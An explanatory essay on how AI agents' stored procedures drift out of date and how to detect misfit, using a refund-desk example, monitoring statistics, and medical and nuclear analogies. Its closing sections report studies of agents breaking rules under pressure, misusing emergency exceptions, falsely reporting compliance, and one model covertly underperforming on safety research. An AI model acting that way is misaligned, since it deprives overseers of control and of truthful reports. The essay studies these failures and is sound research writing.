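Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, extracted a median of 22 such details per agent skill, though some were only incidental mentions. If a procedure depends on 22 assumptions and each has, for illustration, a 2% chance of failing per year, the chance that all of them still hold is 64% (0.98^22) after one year and 26% after three. The procedure's half-life is about 1.6 years, compared with 34 years for a single assumption.

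A procedure can also develop a fault before it has recovered its cost. In the first refund example, the shop needed just over 13 months to recover the $5,000 it spent on writing and upkeep. With 22 such assumptions, there is a 39% chance that at least one will fail in that time. The shop would have to find the fault before repairing it, though the repair itself would often be cheap.

The risk in this model is constant, so passing a review doesn't make the next few months any safer. To keep the chance of an unnoticed failure below 5%, the shop would have to check everything every six weeks. Cutting the number of assumptions from 22 to 11 helps more, doubling the half-life to 3.1 years.

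Real assumptions are rarely independent. If ten of the 22 concern the same database, one upgrade may break all ten. Counting them as one assumption leaves 13 and raises the half-life to about 2.6 years. The 2% figure is also invented, and a website's layout will surely change more often than the meaning of an order date.

### Skills that get worse through editing

Some agents write and revise their own skills, which should keep the skills current. But *SKILL-KD* (Shi, Dou and colleagues, July 2026) found that the revisions can cause a different kind of decay. In its method, a weak model, Qwen3.5-4B, attempts a task. If it fails, a stronger model, Qwen3.7-plus, attempts the same task, and an editing agent compares the two attempts and writes a rule. The weak model then tries again with the rule. If it still fails, the editing agent revises the rule, for up to three versions in all. A rule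 enters the library only if the weak model succeeds with it.

One experiment compared an editor that could look up the history of earlier edits, and the cases behind them, with one that could not. Without the history, the library grew to 85 rules and the weak model averaged 58.7% across five benchmarks. With it, the library had 38 rules and the model averaged 66.8%. With no skills, the model averaged 43.5%.

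Shi and colleagues describe three patterns in the edits made without the history:

- **Case-specific drift.** The editor kept changing one rule to suit the latest case. A rule about extracting numbers from documents first told the model to keep units, as in "10 mg", then to drop units that the question had already given, and later changed again for currencies. Each edit was reasonable alone, but the editor couldn't see which earlier cases the rule had to cover.
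- **Skill bloat.** The editor added many narrow rules that were correct but tied to one task. The spreadsheet library reached 50 rules, some of them about particular cells. With the history, six rules covered the same work.
- **Destructive updates.** A new edit erased something useful. One spreadsheet rule explained how to calculate a bonus across income bands. A later edit turned it into general advice to write working code, which fixed one failure but weakened the earlier instructions.

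A refund desk could make the same mistakes without any AI. A manager who rewrites the definition of "unused" after every complaint is changing the rule to fit the latest case, and another who edits the wording of node 5 might delete the branch for unclear answers.

The number of rules doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy. Accuracy fell most in mathematics, from 54.8% to 27.4%, where the library had five rules without the history and four with it. That benchmark accounts for about two-thirds of the difference in the averages. Each score also came from a single run.

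Errors in a library can spread as well. *SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build up skills over a series of tasks, found that when an agent saved an incorrect skill, the flaw often carried over to later tasks. The best libraries usually had one or a few skills that the agent revised repeatedly. Li reports that simple methods of finding the right skill can also start to fail once a library holds tens or hundreds of skills, so a correct skill may become less useful as the library grows.

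*SkillLens* (2026) observes that most research on skill libraries concerns building or enlarging them rather than maintaining them, and that people still have to decide whether a new version's improvements outweigh what it made worse.

### Whether a policy stays current for longer

An agent that works directly from the policy has no procedure steps to go out of date. If the shop changes "30 days" to "60 days" in the first clause, the agent can apply the new limit to the next customer. It may also adapt if the courier renames a field, because it reads each tool's description before using it. A policy also usually contains fewer technical details. If the two refund clauses depended on five assumptions instead of 22, each with the same 2% yearly risk, their half-life would be nearly seven years.

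But the agent still relies on the same records. If the courier overwrites its promised delivery dates, the agent will conclude that a late parcel arrived on time and may refuse the refund for a reason that looks sound.

Policies also go out of date. Medical guidelines are closer to policies than to procedures, since many of their recommendations leave the steps to the clinician, and half of them were out of date within five or six years. The refund policy could go out of date if a new law gave customers 45 days to return goods, or if the shop began selling downloads, which customers can't return unused. An agent that followed the old policy would then decide some refunds wrongly.

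The model's own knowledge can also go out of date. To apply the word "fairly", the agent draws on what it learned in training about shops, customers and consumer law, some of which may have changed since. Shi and colleagues note that when the environment changes, updating the knowledge stored in a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) requires retraining. A shop that rents its model can't retrain it, but can put newer facts in the prompt if someone realises that the model's knowledge is outdated.

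Moving to a newer model updates the agent's knowledge but may also change how it reads the policy. Customers with late parcels might start to receive vouchers instead of refunds even though the shop's two clauses had not changed. To trace a decision as it could with a frozen graph, the shop would have to record both the model version and the policy version.

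## How an agent can notice that a procedure no longer fits

Records of the model and policy versions help trace a bad decision, but only after someone has noticed that it was bad. The cause may be a misfit between the procedure and the case, either because the procedure is stale or because its writer never foresaw such a case. The agent and the software around it can look for a misfit by testing the procedure's assumptions before a run, comparing each step's result with the expected one during the run, and tracking how often things go wrong over many runs.

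### Testing the assumptions before a run

A procedure mentions many things that it doesn't depend on. A skill for installing software might give a version number in both a comment and the installation command. A new release can break the command, but the outdated comment won't affect the installation. A monitor that flags either number whenever it is out of date will often raise false alarms, and staff will learn to ignore it.

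In May 2026, Fan and colleagues described a monitor called SkillGuard that separates the two kinds of mention before it tests anything:

1. Pattern-matching software searches the skill for 15 kinds of detail, such as web addresses, version numbers and names of settings.
2. A language model adds assumptions that the patterns miss, such as the format of a tool's reply. It marks each item as operational if the skill relies on it, or incidental if not.
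3. The software tests only the operational items. If it has a list of known changes, it looks for matches. Otherwise it consults live sources, for example by checking whether a web address still responds or whether a public software catalogue still lists a version.
4. When a test fails, a model receives the outdated value, the passage that relies on it and, where known, the new value, and then repairs the skill.

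The researchers tested SkillGuard on DriftBench, their set of 880 pairs, each with a skill and a possible change. A model generated 174 of the harmful changes, and the researchers collected another 107 from public software catalogues and release notes. The remaining 599 pairs are controls, in which the skill should still work. Some controls only rearrange the text, while others change a value that the skill doesn't rely on. People rechecked 176 of the pairs and corrected details in 14, but never had to change the label for whether the skill had gone stale.

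| Method | Harmful changes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| SkillGuard | 76% | 0% |
| A model extracting assumptions in one pass | 45% | 0% |
| Searching for changed text | 30% | 0% |
| Plain probes of every address and version | 30% | 40% |
| Scanning a database of software versions | 11% | 10% |
| Trial run in a full working environment (simulated) | 100% | 0% |

SkillGuard raised no false alarms in the 599 controls, so its true false-alarm rate on cases like these is probably below 0.6%. Its 76% detection rate is less certain because it comes from only 42 changes. SkillGuard caught 32 of them when it used Qwen3.6-Plus, the best of five models. With the weakest model, it caught 24%.

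A test on 49 real skills, without a list of known changes, was harder. The researchers recorded in advance that 22 of the skills had gone stale. SkillGuard flagged 14 skills, 12 of them correctly (86% precision), and missed the other 10 stale skills. The two apparent false alarms later turned out to be real changes, but the researchers kept the original figure. An alarm from SkillGuard therefore deserves attention, but the absence of one is weak evidence that a skill is still up to date.

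The failed tests also helped with repairs. A model told only that a skill was stale fixed 2 of 20, one given a plain description of the change fixed 12 of 20, and one given SkillGuard's records fixed 25 of 32 (78%). The difference between the last two results could be due to chance. SkillGuard had caught only those 32 of the original 42 changes, so 25 of the 42 were both found and fixed. The researchers counted a repair as successful if the new value had replaced the old one, which doesn't prove that the skill worked afterwards.

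SkillGuard was best at detecting changes to web addresses and version numbers. It detected only three of five changes to data formats, and none of its repairs worked when a service had changed how users log in. It also can't test an assumption that nobody can look up. At the refund desk, it would probably detect the courier's service moving to a new web address, but it would be much less likely to detect the courier overwriting its promised delivery dates, because the new dates would still look valid.

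An agent that knows exactly what has changed may still miss some of the instructions the change affects. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) gave six leading agents the official record of a software update and asked them to correct the skills written for the old version. Each of the 105 updates tested had made some instructions obsolete, with a median of 92 lines per update. The agents scored between 29.9% and 69.7% on a measure that penalises both missing obsolete lines and changing lines that the update hadn't clearly made obsolete. Some agents overlooked whole files, and those that edited more widely tended to rewrite sound advice.

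It is easier to test assumptions that the writer recorded at the start. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) recommends that authors list the tools, versions and conditions a skill requires, along with checks that they are in place. For the refund graph, a short list might look like this:

| Assumption | Test before a run |
|---|---|
| The returns period is still 30 days | Compare the current policy's version number with the one the manager compiled |
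| The order database still returns the order date | Look up a test order whose date the shop knows |
| The courier keeps the original promised date | Look up a parcel that the shop knows arrived late |
| Customers usually tell the truth about used goods | None; the shop needs warehouse inspections |

The first test would have caught the forgotten Christmas extension. The third is a small version of the trial run in DriftBench. It would catch the overwritten dates because it compares the courier's answer with one the shop already knows. The shop would have to choose a recent late parcel each time, since the courier might change only its new records. The tests can also go out of date. *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026) found checks in a software agent's history that had once been useful but no longer ran on the path the agent now took.

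### Comparing each step with its expected result

Assumptions can also fail partway through a case. A payment may not go through, or a customer may mention something that contradicts an earlier assumption. To catch this, the software needs each step's preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the step begins, and its postconditions, which are facts that should hold once it has finished.

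This approach comes from robotics. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) described two programs for a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. STRIPS made the plans, and PLANEX, introduced in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971), supervised the robot as it carried them out. STRIPS stored each action's preconditions, along with the facts the action would make true and those it would make false. For example, the robot could push a box through a door only if it was in the same room as the box and the door led to the next room. Afterwards, the robot and the box would both be in the next room and no longer in the first.

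At every step, PLANEX had to determine whether the plan had worked so far, which part was still needed, and whether the robot could carry out that part in the current state of the world. To do this, it used a list of facts for each point in the plan. If every fact on a list was true, the rest of the plan from that point should succeed.

A robot plans to fetch a box from the room next door by going through the door and then pushing the box back. The list for the first step requires the robot to be in its own room, the box to be next door, and a door to connect the two rooms. The list for the second step requires the robot and the box to both be next door. The last list is the goal, a box in the robot's original room.

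PLANEX checked these lists from the end of the plan backwards. If someone had already moved the box, the goal was true and the robot could stop. If the robot had failed to get through the door, the first list was still true, so the robot tried again. If none of the lists was true, the plan no longer fitted the world, and PLANEX used STRIPS to make a new one.

The refund graph already contains some preconditions, such as the checks that must pass before node 7 issues the refund. Node 7's postcondition could be that the order now shows one refund, for the amount the customer confirmed. After a surprise, the agent should stop if a later step relies on a fact that is now in doubt, or if continuing could do harm that is hard to undo.

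| Surprise | Stop? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The customer mistypes the order number, then corrects it | No | The corrected number meets the precondition |
| The courier's website fails to respond once | No | The agent can safely repeat a lookup |
| The payment tool reports success, but the order shows no refund | Yes | A second attempt might pay the customer twice |
| The courier's record has the parcel arriving before the shop sent it | Yes | The check for late delivery relies on these dates |
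| The customer describes a parcel that arrived yesterday, but the record puts delivery three weeks ago | Yes, before refusing | Either account could be wrong, and the refusal depends on which |
| The customer is angry | No | No step relies on the customer's mood |

Software can also measure surprise without a list of conditions for every step. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) scores how unusual an agent's behaviour is as it works and raises an alarm when unusual behaviour accumulates. One reason to do this during the run is that failures are hard to diagnose afterwards. In earlier research the paper cites, attempts to identify the step responsible for a failure were right only 14.2% of the time.

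Conditions on individual steps can't catch every case that a procedure doesn't fit. When the manager's original six steps lead an agent to refuse the late kettle, every precondition holds and every step produces the expected result. If the shop has written down the reason for the rule, the software could also have a model check, before every refusal, whether anything in the conversation suggests that the reason doesn't apply.

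### Monitors that enforce the procedure

Many monitors instead aim to keep the agent on the procedure. *SKILLSENTRY* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) describes one such system. A model reads a skill and lists its steps, their required order and which ones the agent can't skip. It then uses records of successful and failed runs to learn what each step looks like in practice and which actions tend to precede a failure.

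While the agent works, SkillSentry compares each planned action with this list. It blocks an action that belongs to a later step and reminds the agent what is missing. In one economics task, an agent tried to adjust its figures for inflation before converting quarterly data to annual data, and SkillSentry made it convert the data first. SkillSentry also blocks an action that has led to failure before, but only on the first attempt, so an agent that still considers the action right can try it again. If the agent tries to finish without completing a required step, SkillSentry sends it back.

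Lu and colleagues tested the system on 15 skills with four combinations of agent and model: Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.6, and Codex with GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. Average success rose from 62.6% to 77.7%, and results varied less between repeated tests. Token use rose by about 9%. They chose only skills that all four combinations had completed at least once in five attempts, so the agents became more reliable at tasks they could already sometimes complete.

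SkillSentry's researchers state that it relies on the written procedure being correct. It learns better advice for each step from new runs, but it doesn't revise the steps themselves. If a step had become pointless and a sensible agent skipped it, SkillSentry would make the agent go back and do it. At the refund desk, it would make the agent look up the order date, but the agent would still wrongly refuse a refund for the late kettle.

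Its log might still be useful to the manager. If agents keep trying to skip the same step, the agents may be careless, or the step may no longer make sense. Someone would have to read a few of the cases to find out which.

### Why misfit is hard to see from inside

A procedure shapes what the agent looks at. For a late return, the manager's six steps end at the date check, so the agent has no reason to open the courier's record, which contains the one fact that would show the refusal is unfair. The procedure also defines when the job is finished. An agent that has completed every step will probably report success, and agents' reports are unreliable even when the rules are clear.

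An agent may also trust a stored procedure because it worked before. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) warns that an agent may turn one successful run into a skill and replay it in a situation it no longer fits, because the agent rarely reconsiders where the skill came from or how old it is.

*Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, August 2026) provides the best evidence that a procedure can mislead while appearing suitable. Agents running Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the same tasks with different skills or with none. The researchers blamed a skill for a failure if the agent failed with it but succeeded without it or with a similar skill. They blamed it for wasted work if both runs succeeded but the skill more than doubled either the tokens or the time and increased the other.

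They found 307 such cases, 125 failures and 182 cases of wasted work. In only 2 of the 125 failures did they conclude that the agent should not have used the skill for that task at all. The other skills were on the right subject but wrong in some detail:

| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| The agent did a required part of the task wrongly, left it out or ran out of time | 86 |
| It put its work in the wrong place | 24 |
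| It worked in a different software environment from the one the task used | 13 |
| The skill did not apply to the task | 2 |

In one task the agent had to calculate a country's net exports as a percentage of GDP. With the skill, it gave a plain ratio, so every figure was a hundred times too small. In another, a program's settings had to specify a language model. The skill's example showed several other settings but not that one, and the agent left it out too. Dong and colleagues conclude that agents often mistake a skill's examples and defaults for the requirements of the task. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) likewise lists following a skill too rigidly among the main ways skills fail.

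Most of the wasted work came from unnecessary steps. In 67 of the 182 cases, the agent tested or rechecked its work far more than the task needed. The length of the skill and its supporting documents explained only 46 cases.

The study doesn't show how often skills do harm, because the researchers were searching for failures and had more than 20,000 possible comparisons. In 87 of the 125 failures, the successful run used another skill, so those cases don't show that the agent would have done better without a skill. An agent can also fail one run and succeed in another by chance, although the researchers removed cases with weak evidence. The figure of 2 out of 125 partly reflects how they chose the skills. They added only skills whose descriptions closely matched the originals, and let the agent decline to use them, so obviously unsuitable skills had little chance to cause failures.

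However, that selection resembles what happens in practice, because a business wouldn't knowingly give a refund agent a procedure for booking flights. Checking whether the procedure covers the right subject would have prevented almost none of these failures.

The causes of failure were much easier to identify by comparing a failed run with a successful one. When shown both, GPT-5.5 chose the same broad category of cause as the researchers in 117 of the 125 cases. The agent in the failed run had no second run for comparison.

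### Watching the failure rate

A procedure that no longer fits will produce more wrong refusals, though a single one looks like bad luck. Suppose 2% of the shop's returns normally go wrong and the manager wants to know quickly if the rate rises to 6%. A monthly average would be slow to show the rise, and good weeks could hide a bad one. Factories have long used a better method, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), and surgeons now use it to monitor complications. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) describes the version for outcomes that are either good or bad.

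The method keeps a running score. Each case changes the score according to how much better the higher failure rate explains the result than the normal rate does:

- After a failure, add ln(0.06 / 0.02) ≈ 1.10.
- After a success, add ln(0.94 / 0.98) ≈ −0.042, which means subtracting 0.042.
- If the score falls below zero, set it back to zero.
- If the score reaches 4, sound the alarm.

A failure raises the score from 0 to 1.10. Ten successes then lower it to 0.68, and a second failure raises it to 1.78. If no more failures follow, the score returns to zero after another 43 successes. Starting from zero, triggering the alarm takes at least four failures close together, such as four within 13 cases or five within 40.

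While the failure rate is 2%, the score falls by an average of 0.98 × 0.042 − 0.02 × 1.10 ≈ 0.019 per case, so it stays near zero. At 6%, it rises on average by 0.06 × 1.10 − 0.94 × 0.042 ≈ 0.027 per case. Reaching 4 therefore takes roughly 4 / 0.027, or about 150 cases after the change. The true average is nearer 130, because the floor at zero stops long runs of successes from counting against later failures. A shop with 1,000 returns a month would get the alarm within about five days. By then, around nine customers would have had a bad result, compared with the three expected at the old rate.

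The alarm will sometimes sound when nothing has changed, because failures cluster by chance. With these settings that happens about once every 4,000 cases, or every four months. Raising the alarm level from 4 to 5 would cut false alarms to about a third, but detecting a real change would take nearly 40 more cases. Lowering it to 3 would make false alarms more frequent and detection faster. The right level depends on how disruptive a false alarm is. The shop can tolerate a few a year if a manager only has to read ten recent cases each time, but not if each one shuts down the refund desk.

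The weights given to failures and successes matter as much as the alarm level. In this example, one failure counts as much as 26 successes. Many agents that store their own procedures use a cruder method, adding a point when a procedure works and subtracting one when it doesn't. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Many Steps into One* that this method is poor at detecting a procedure that has become only partly wrong. If the procedure's failure rate rises from 5% to 25%, it still succeeds three times out of four, so its points keep rising. Without a cap on points, counters modelled on two existing systems have at least a 50% and an 89% chance, respectively, of never rejecting it. In an experiment with questions about changing facts, such counters left about half of 156 stale memories in use at the end, compared with 2% for a method weighted like the CUSUM.

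### What the statistics miss

The CUSUM counts only cases whose result someone has checked. If staff review one return in ten, it takes 1,500 returns, or six weeks, to get 150 checked cases. Complaints are free to collect, but they arrive late and miss many of the wrong refusals. The shop also can't score the agent against the procedure, because every wrong refusal that followed a bad rule would then count as a success.

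The manager must also know the normal failure rate. If the manager assumed 2% but the true rate were 3%, false alarms would come about five times as often. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) notes that standard methods of this kind often need a known starting pattern, which is rarely available for the free text that language models read and write. A harder mix of cases can also set off the alarm. Cordier and colleagues account for this by adjusting each surgeon's score for the risk of each operation. The shop could similarly expect more failures from returns with disputed damage than from sealed boxes.

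An overall rate also hides problems that affect only a few customers. Suppose 3% of returns come from overseas and the agent starts wrongly refusing them all. The total failure rate rises from 2% to about 5%, and the alarm sounds after around 270 cases, or eight days. A separate chart for overseas orders, designed to detect a jump from 2% to 50%, would sound after two wrong refusals in a row, or about two days. But the manager has to think of the group in advance, and every extra chart adds false alarms.

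Rare, severe failures are the hardest to detect in time. Suppose the agent sends a large refund to the wrong person once in 5,000 cases, and a change in the payment system raises that to once in 1,000. A CUSUM designed for that rise, with the alarm threshold still at 4, would need about 4,900 cases, or nearly five months, to detect it. By then the agent would have sent about five large refunds to the wrong people. The shop should investigate every mistake like this rather than wait for a pattern. It should also investigate every near miss, such as a payment that a check blocked at the last moment.

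Zhou and colleagues prove a related limit on stored procedures that an agent judges only by their own results. If facts keep changing, a rarely used procedure may become outdated before it has handled enough cases to give the agent any reason to trust it. They conclude that an agent should keep reasoning through rare cases in full.

### Comparing the procedure with the policy

Zhou and colleagues also suggest a way to test a procedure before relying on it. The agent keeps reasoning through each case while software records the answer the stored procedure would have given. The procedure takes over only once it has proved more useful. In one of their examples, a procedure qualified to take over after 33 checked answers. A change in the facts then cut its accuracy from 100% to 37%, and the monitor detected this on the fourth checked answer.

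A refund desk could continue the comparison after the procedure takes over, with the roles reversed. The workflow graph would decide each return, and a second agent with only the policy would decide a sample of the same cases without acting on them. Staff would review any disagreements. Under the original six steps, the late kettle would produce a disagreement even though every step had worked. The comparison is similar to the paired runs that made harmful skills easier to diagnose.

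If the shop refused 100 returns a month, checking them all would cost $40 at the earlier invented price of $0.40 for reasoning through a case. Refusals are the best place to start because they include the late and faulty kettles. The shop would also need to check a sample of approved refunds to catch customers who should not have been paid.

Some disagreements would come from the second agent's mistakes, so staff would have to judge which decision was right. The agents could also agree on a wrong decision, since both rely on the same courier records.

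## What an agent should do when the procedure does not fit

An agent that suspects that a procedure does not fit the case has to decide what to do while the customer waits. It can continue with the procedure, stop and escalate, reason from the policy instead, or depart from both on its own judgement.

For the kettle that arrived on day 31, the agent could continue with the manager's original six steps and refuse the refund. It could escalate by sending the case to the manager with the courier's record attached. Or it could fall back on the policy and apply the fairness clause, which authorises some remedy without specifying which.

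The agent needs its own judgement when neither the procedure nor the policy covers the case. Suppose a customer says her new kettle is smoking. The procedure leads to a refusal because she has used the kettle, and neither it nor the policy mentions safety. The agent should still tell her at once to switch off the power, because waiting for a manager could be dangerous and the advice does almost no harm if she is mistaken.

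### A rule based on expected loss

Let q be the probability that the procedure doesn't fit the case. Let M be the cost of following a procedure that doesn't fit, D the cost of departing from one that does, and A the cost of asking someone who will give the right answer. If the right choice costs nothing, the expected losses are:

- Continue: q × M
- Depart: (1 − q) × D
- Ask: A

The agent should choose the option with the smallest expected loss. Asking is better than continuing when q is above A / M, and better than departing from the procedure when q is below 1 − A / D.

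Suppose the shop also sells expensive coffee machines. Wrongly refusing a return costs it $500, mostly in lost business, while wrongly paying for one costs $200 after the shop resells the machine. Asking the manager costs $15 (all figures are invented). Asking is then best for any q between 0.03 and 0.925. If q is 0.10, for example, continuing would lose $50 on average and departing would lose $180.

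The range is wide because asking the manager costs much less than either mistake. For a kettle, each mistake might cost $20 and asking $8, so asking is best only when the probability is between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent should therefore take most doubts about coffee machines to the manager and settle most doubts about kettles itself.

"Depart" in this rule means either falling back on the policy or acting on the agent's own judgement. Falling back on the policy is usually safer because the shop has already approved it.

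### When nobody can answer, or the estimates are wrong

If nobody can answer in time, the agent should depart from the procedure when q is above D / (M + D), which is about 0.29 for the coffee machine. It should therefore sometimes depart even when the procedure is probably right, because wrongly refusing costs two and a half times as much as wrongly paying.

Often the agent can wait, which amounts to asking at a higher cost. If waiting until morning raises the cost of asking from $15 to $60, asking is still best for any q between 0.12 and 0.70. If asking costs more than M × D / (M + D), or about $143, it isn't worthwhile at any q. The agent may also be able to reduce the cost of a mistake, for example by accepting the coffee machine back today and holding the payment until the manager has read the case.

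The rule also requires q to be well calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the cases an agent rates at 10% turn out to be misfits. An agent that estimates 2% when the true figure is 10% will continue with the procedure and lose an average of $50, when asking would have cost $15. An agent that estimates 95% when the true figure is 60% will depart from the procedure and lose an average of $80.

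Checking the calibration is hard when the threshold is as low as 0.03, because staff would have to review about 1,100 cases to measure a 3% misfit rate to within one percentage point. The manager would probably do better to use the rule to choose a few fixed triggers for escalation, such as two records that disagree, than to let the agent calculate q for each customer.

Finally, the agent may be right that the procedure doesn't fit and still choose the wrong remedy. If it does so with probability w, at a cost of R, the expected loss from departing becomes

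(1 − q) × D + q × w × R

Suppose R is $500 and w is 0.3. Even if the agent is certain that the procedure is wrong, departing from it loses an average of $150, ten times the $15 cost of asking. Acting alone would be better only if the agent chose the wrong remedy less than 3% of the time. The person who answers can also be wrong. A manager who just reads step 3 back to the agent adds $15 to the cost and leaves the customer with the same refusal.

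### Doctors who override warnings

Hospitals have extensive records of experts going against software's advice. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn of an allergy, a dangerous combination or an excessive dose, and the doctor can usually override the warning by giving a reason. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies of such overrides in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. Across the studies, prescribers overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of warnings, and reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate.

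Much of that spread comes from the type of warning. The table uses the individual results listed in the review, which differ slightly from the ranges in its abstract.

| Warning about | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Allergy | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 82–98% |
| Dose | 44–89% |
| Combination of drugs | 0–84% |
| Kidney function | 12–88% |
| Patient's age | 14–57% |

Prescribers are usually right to override allergy warnings, because many concern a drug the patient has already taken safely or one only related to the drug that caused the reaction. Warnings about weak kidneys are more often correct, but prescribers override most of those too. Poly and colleagues attribute this partly to alert fatigue, in which people who see too many pointless warnings start to dismiss the important ones. In terms of the rule, prescribers may have come to assume a high q for every warning.

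Even for the same type of warning, the share of overrides judged appropriate can vary widely. It was 27% in one study of kidney warnings in intensive care and 87.5% in another. Each study drew up its own criteria, which may explain some of the difference. Still, whether an override is appropriate seems to matter for patients. In one intensive care study, there were 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries for every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 for every 100 appropriate ones.

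The 29.4% figure comes from Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*. Prescribers at clinics linked to two Boston hospitals overrode 78.2% of 4,120 kidney warnings. The researchers checked 289 of the overrides against six months of kidney tests, the patient's notes and any earlier attempts to use another drug.

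The reasons prescribers gave were a poor guide to whether they were right. In a subset of 250 overrides, the most common reason, given 180 times, was that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Reviewers found only 58 of those 180 overrides appropriate. The number of overrides did not identify the people with poor judgement either. Almost half of the warnings went to 40 of the 584 prescribers, and the most frequent overriders were right about as often as the others (28.4% against 31.6%).

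Reviewers should be equally cautious about a refund agent's stated reason. If nobody checks it, "the customer seems honest" is no more useful to them than "tolerated before". A reason such as "the courier delivered on day 31" is better because software can check it against a record.

### Nuclear operators who reason beyond the text

Operators in a nuclear emergency may have no time to ask anyone outside the control room. Before the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, plants used event-based procedures, with different steps for each type of accident. *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* (Lochbaum, 2016) explains that workers had to diagnose the cause before they knew which steps to take. Even after a correct diagnosis, the procedures helped little if the equipment they called for had failed.

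The industry then moved to symptom-based procedures, in which operators respond to conditions such as temperature and pressure without first identifying the cause. A refund desk could similarly check how long the customer has had the goods, rather than use an event-based procedure that might have separate branches for parcels sent to the wrong city and for courier strikes. This check would also cover delays that the manager had not anticipated.

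Symptom-based procedures also have gaps. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, an early assessment of the approach, raised the concern that different accidents can share symptoms. A symptom can also fail to appear. Massaiu (2016), in *Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies*, recounts a 1993 accident at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where a steam generator tube ruptured. The radiation monitors were not in alarm when the crew reached the step that tests for a rupture, so the procedure directed them away from that diagnosis. Their training in strict compliance discouraged them from repeating the step. Once they realised what had happened, they deliberately switched to a more general guideline, closer to a policy, that gave them another chance to diagnose the rupture.

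Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, studied crews in training simulators. Up to 11 crews at each of two plants handled two difficult emergencies, for a total of 38 cases. The crews met six kinds of situation that the procedures didn't fully cover. In one, a procedure with the right guidance existed, but the steps the crew was following might never direct them to it. In another, crews that had restored the cooling water had to return to an earlier procedure, and some of its steps would have undone the repair. Most crews noticed this and skipped those steps.

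Crews used their discretion less when the text offered it vaguely. One caution allowed them to start a safety system if conditions "degraded". Most crews didn't recognise that they had a choice, and let conditions worsen until a more explicit criterion was met. The fairness clause could fail in the same way, since an agent may not see "treat customers fairly" as permission to do anything in particular.

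In each scenario, about one crew in ten struggled to find the source of the problem and deal with it. Some crews also departed from the procedure because of a wrong diagnosis. Two crews decided not to start the safety system because they blamed falling readings on normal cooling, when a valve was leaking.

In the two scenarios that involved a leak into another system, some crews split up, with one group working through the procedure while the other looked for the leak. These crews reached the cooldown procedure after an average of 33 minutes, compared with 52 minutes for crews that alternated between the two jobs. The comparison included only 16 crews, and splitting up worked only if the groups kept each other informed. Still, one agent could similarly collect the order details and photographs that any outcome will require while a second agent investigates why the procedure does not fit.

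Massaiu reviewed three later simulator studies of Swedish and American crews. Most of the decisions that operators made on their own improved safety, though some harmed it, and crews that followed the procedures more strictly did worse. This was partly because of the scenarios, since the researchers deliberately gave the American crews situations in which following the procedure literally would fail. The studies are good evidence that trained operators can often cope when a procedure doesn't fit, but they don't show how often that happens or what crews gain from following procedures strictly under ordinary conditions.

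### Agents that break a rule to finish

Language models have so far shown less restraint than those crews. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on 97 office scenarios in which an agent couldn't finish its task without breaking a rule. For example, a payment needed two signatures and had only one. The approvers were away and the agent couldn't contact them, so the right response was to do what it could, stop and report.

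The researchers put the rule either in an internal document or in the user's own instruction. They ran each task with and without pressure to finish. In the runs with pressure, they told the agent to see the work through, and software sent it back up to six times if it stopped early. The table gives the average share of runs in which the agent broke the rule.

| Where the rule was | No pressure to finish | Pressure to finish |
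|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |

In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under pressure, the agent had seen the text of the rule before it first used a work tool. About half of the violations that pressure added came before the software had sent the agent back even once, so the opening instructions were enough to cause those.

The models differed widely in how often they broke the rule. When the rule was in a document and there was pressure to finish, gpt-oss-120b broke it in 89.7% of runs and GLM 5.3 in 1.0%. In a version of each task where the same action was allowed, GLM 5.3 took it in 94.3% of runs, more than any other model, so a general reluctance to act doesn't explain its low violation rate.

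Many agents broke the rule by using an exception that did not apply. The tools often had an emergency option, and the document stated when staff could use it, but the tasks never met those conditions. Of 178 violations that occurred only under pressure, Claude Sonnet 5.5 classified 63 as uses of the emergency option, usually after the normal route was blocked. In one run, Gemma 4 12B noted that the option was for payments a bank had returned, then used it for a payment that lacked a signature. When the user stated the rule directly, the same model kept to it through all six attempts to send it back to work.

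The agents' reports were unreliable too. The agent falsely reported that it had complied in 60 of the 178 cases and disclosed the violation in only 67. The sample included a limited number of cases from each model, so these proportions don't represent agents in general.

Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models. Stopping was always the right answer in their benchmark, so it can't show whether agents depart from the procedure when they should. The results do suggest some easy precautions. A shop can put its most important rules in the agent's instructions instead of leaving them in a handbook, and it can avoid telling the agent never to stop. Software can check the conditions for an emergency option, since an agent can always give a plausible reason for using it.

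An agent may also depart from its instructions by doing less than it could without saying so. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did this on some safety research, and links the worse work to the model's ethical doubts. This is a good reason to require agents to declare every departure.

### Customers who argue for an exception

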